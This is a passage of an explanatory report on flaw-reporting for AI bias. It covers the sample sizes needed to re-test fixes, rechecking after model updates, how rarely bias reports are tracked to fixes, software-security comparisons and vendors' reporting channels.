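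A re-test also needs a sample large enough to support its conclusion. Suppose that after the fix, the program wrongly flags 5% of honest claimants in both groups. With a new sample of the same size, the measured gap would still have a margin of error of about plus or minus 2.4 percentage points. The team could report that the old 7-point gap had gone, but not that the groups' error rates were equal.

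Faults can return when a company updates its model. Cattell and colleagues propose keeping the evidence from each accepted report and rerunning the check at regular intervals.

### How often reports lead to fixes

Nobody appears to have measured how often reports of AI bias lead to fixes. The three companies named in *Gender Shades* all improved their products, but the response to such a prominent study is a poor guide to what happens to an ordinary report. Longpre and colleagues leave it to future research to determine whether FLARE-AI improves reporting and coordination.

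Software security has some figures on how often and how quickly reported faults get fixed, though they may not apply to bias. Google's Chrome browser team took a median of 44 days to fix faults reported by outsiders in 2025, according to *SoK*. When people sent reports in bulk to outside software maintainers, the maintainers fixed only 5% to 26% of the reported faults. A bias tester who sends dozens of automated findings to a small vendor might not get a larger share fixed.

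Many reports may never reach the right person. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) found that 64% of 264 AI vendors had a channel for reporting vulnerabilities, but only 18% explicitly recognised AI vulnerabilities. To measure how often reported bias is fixed, somebody would have to record every report, including unanswered ones, along with the date of any fix and the result of an independent re-test. The proposed Disclosure Coordination Center could keep that record.
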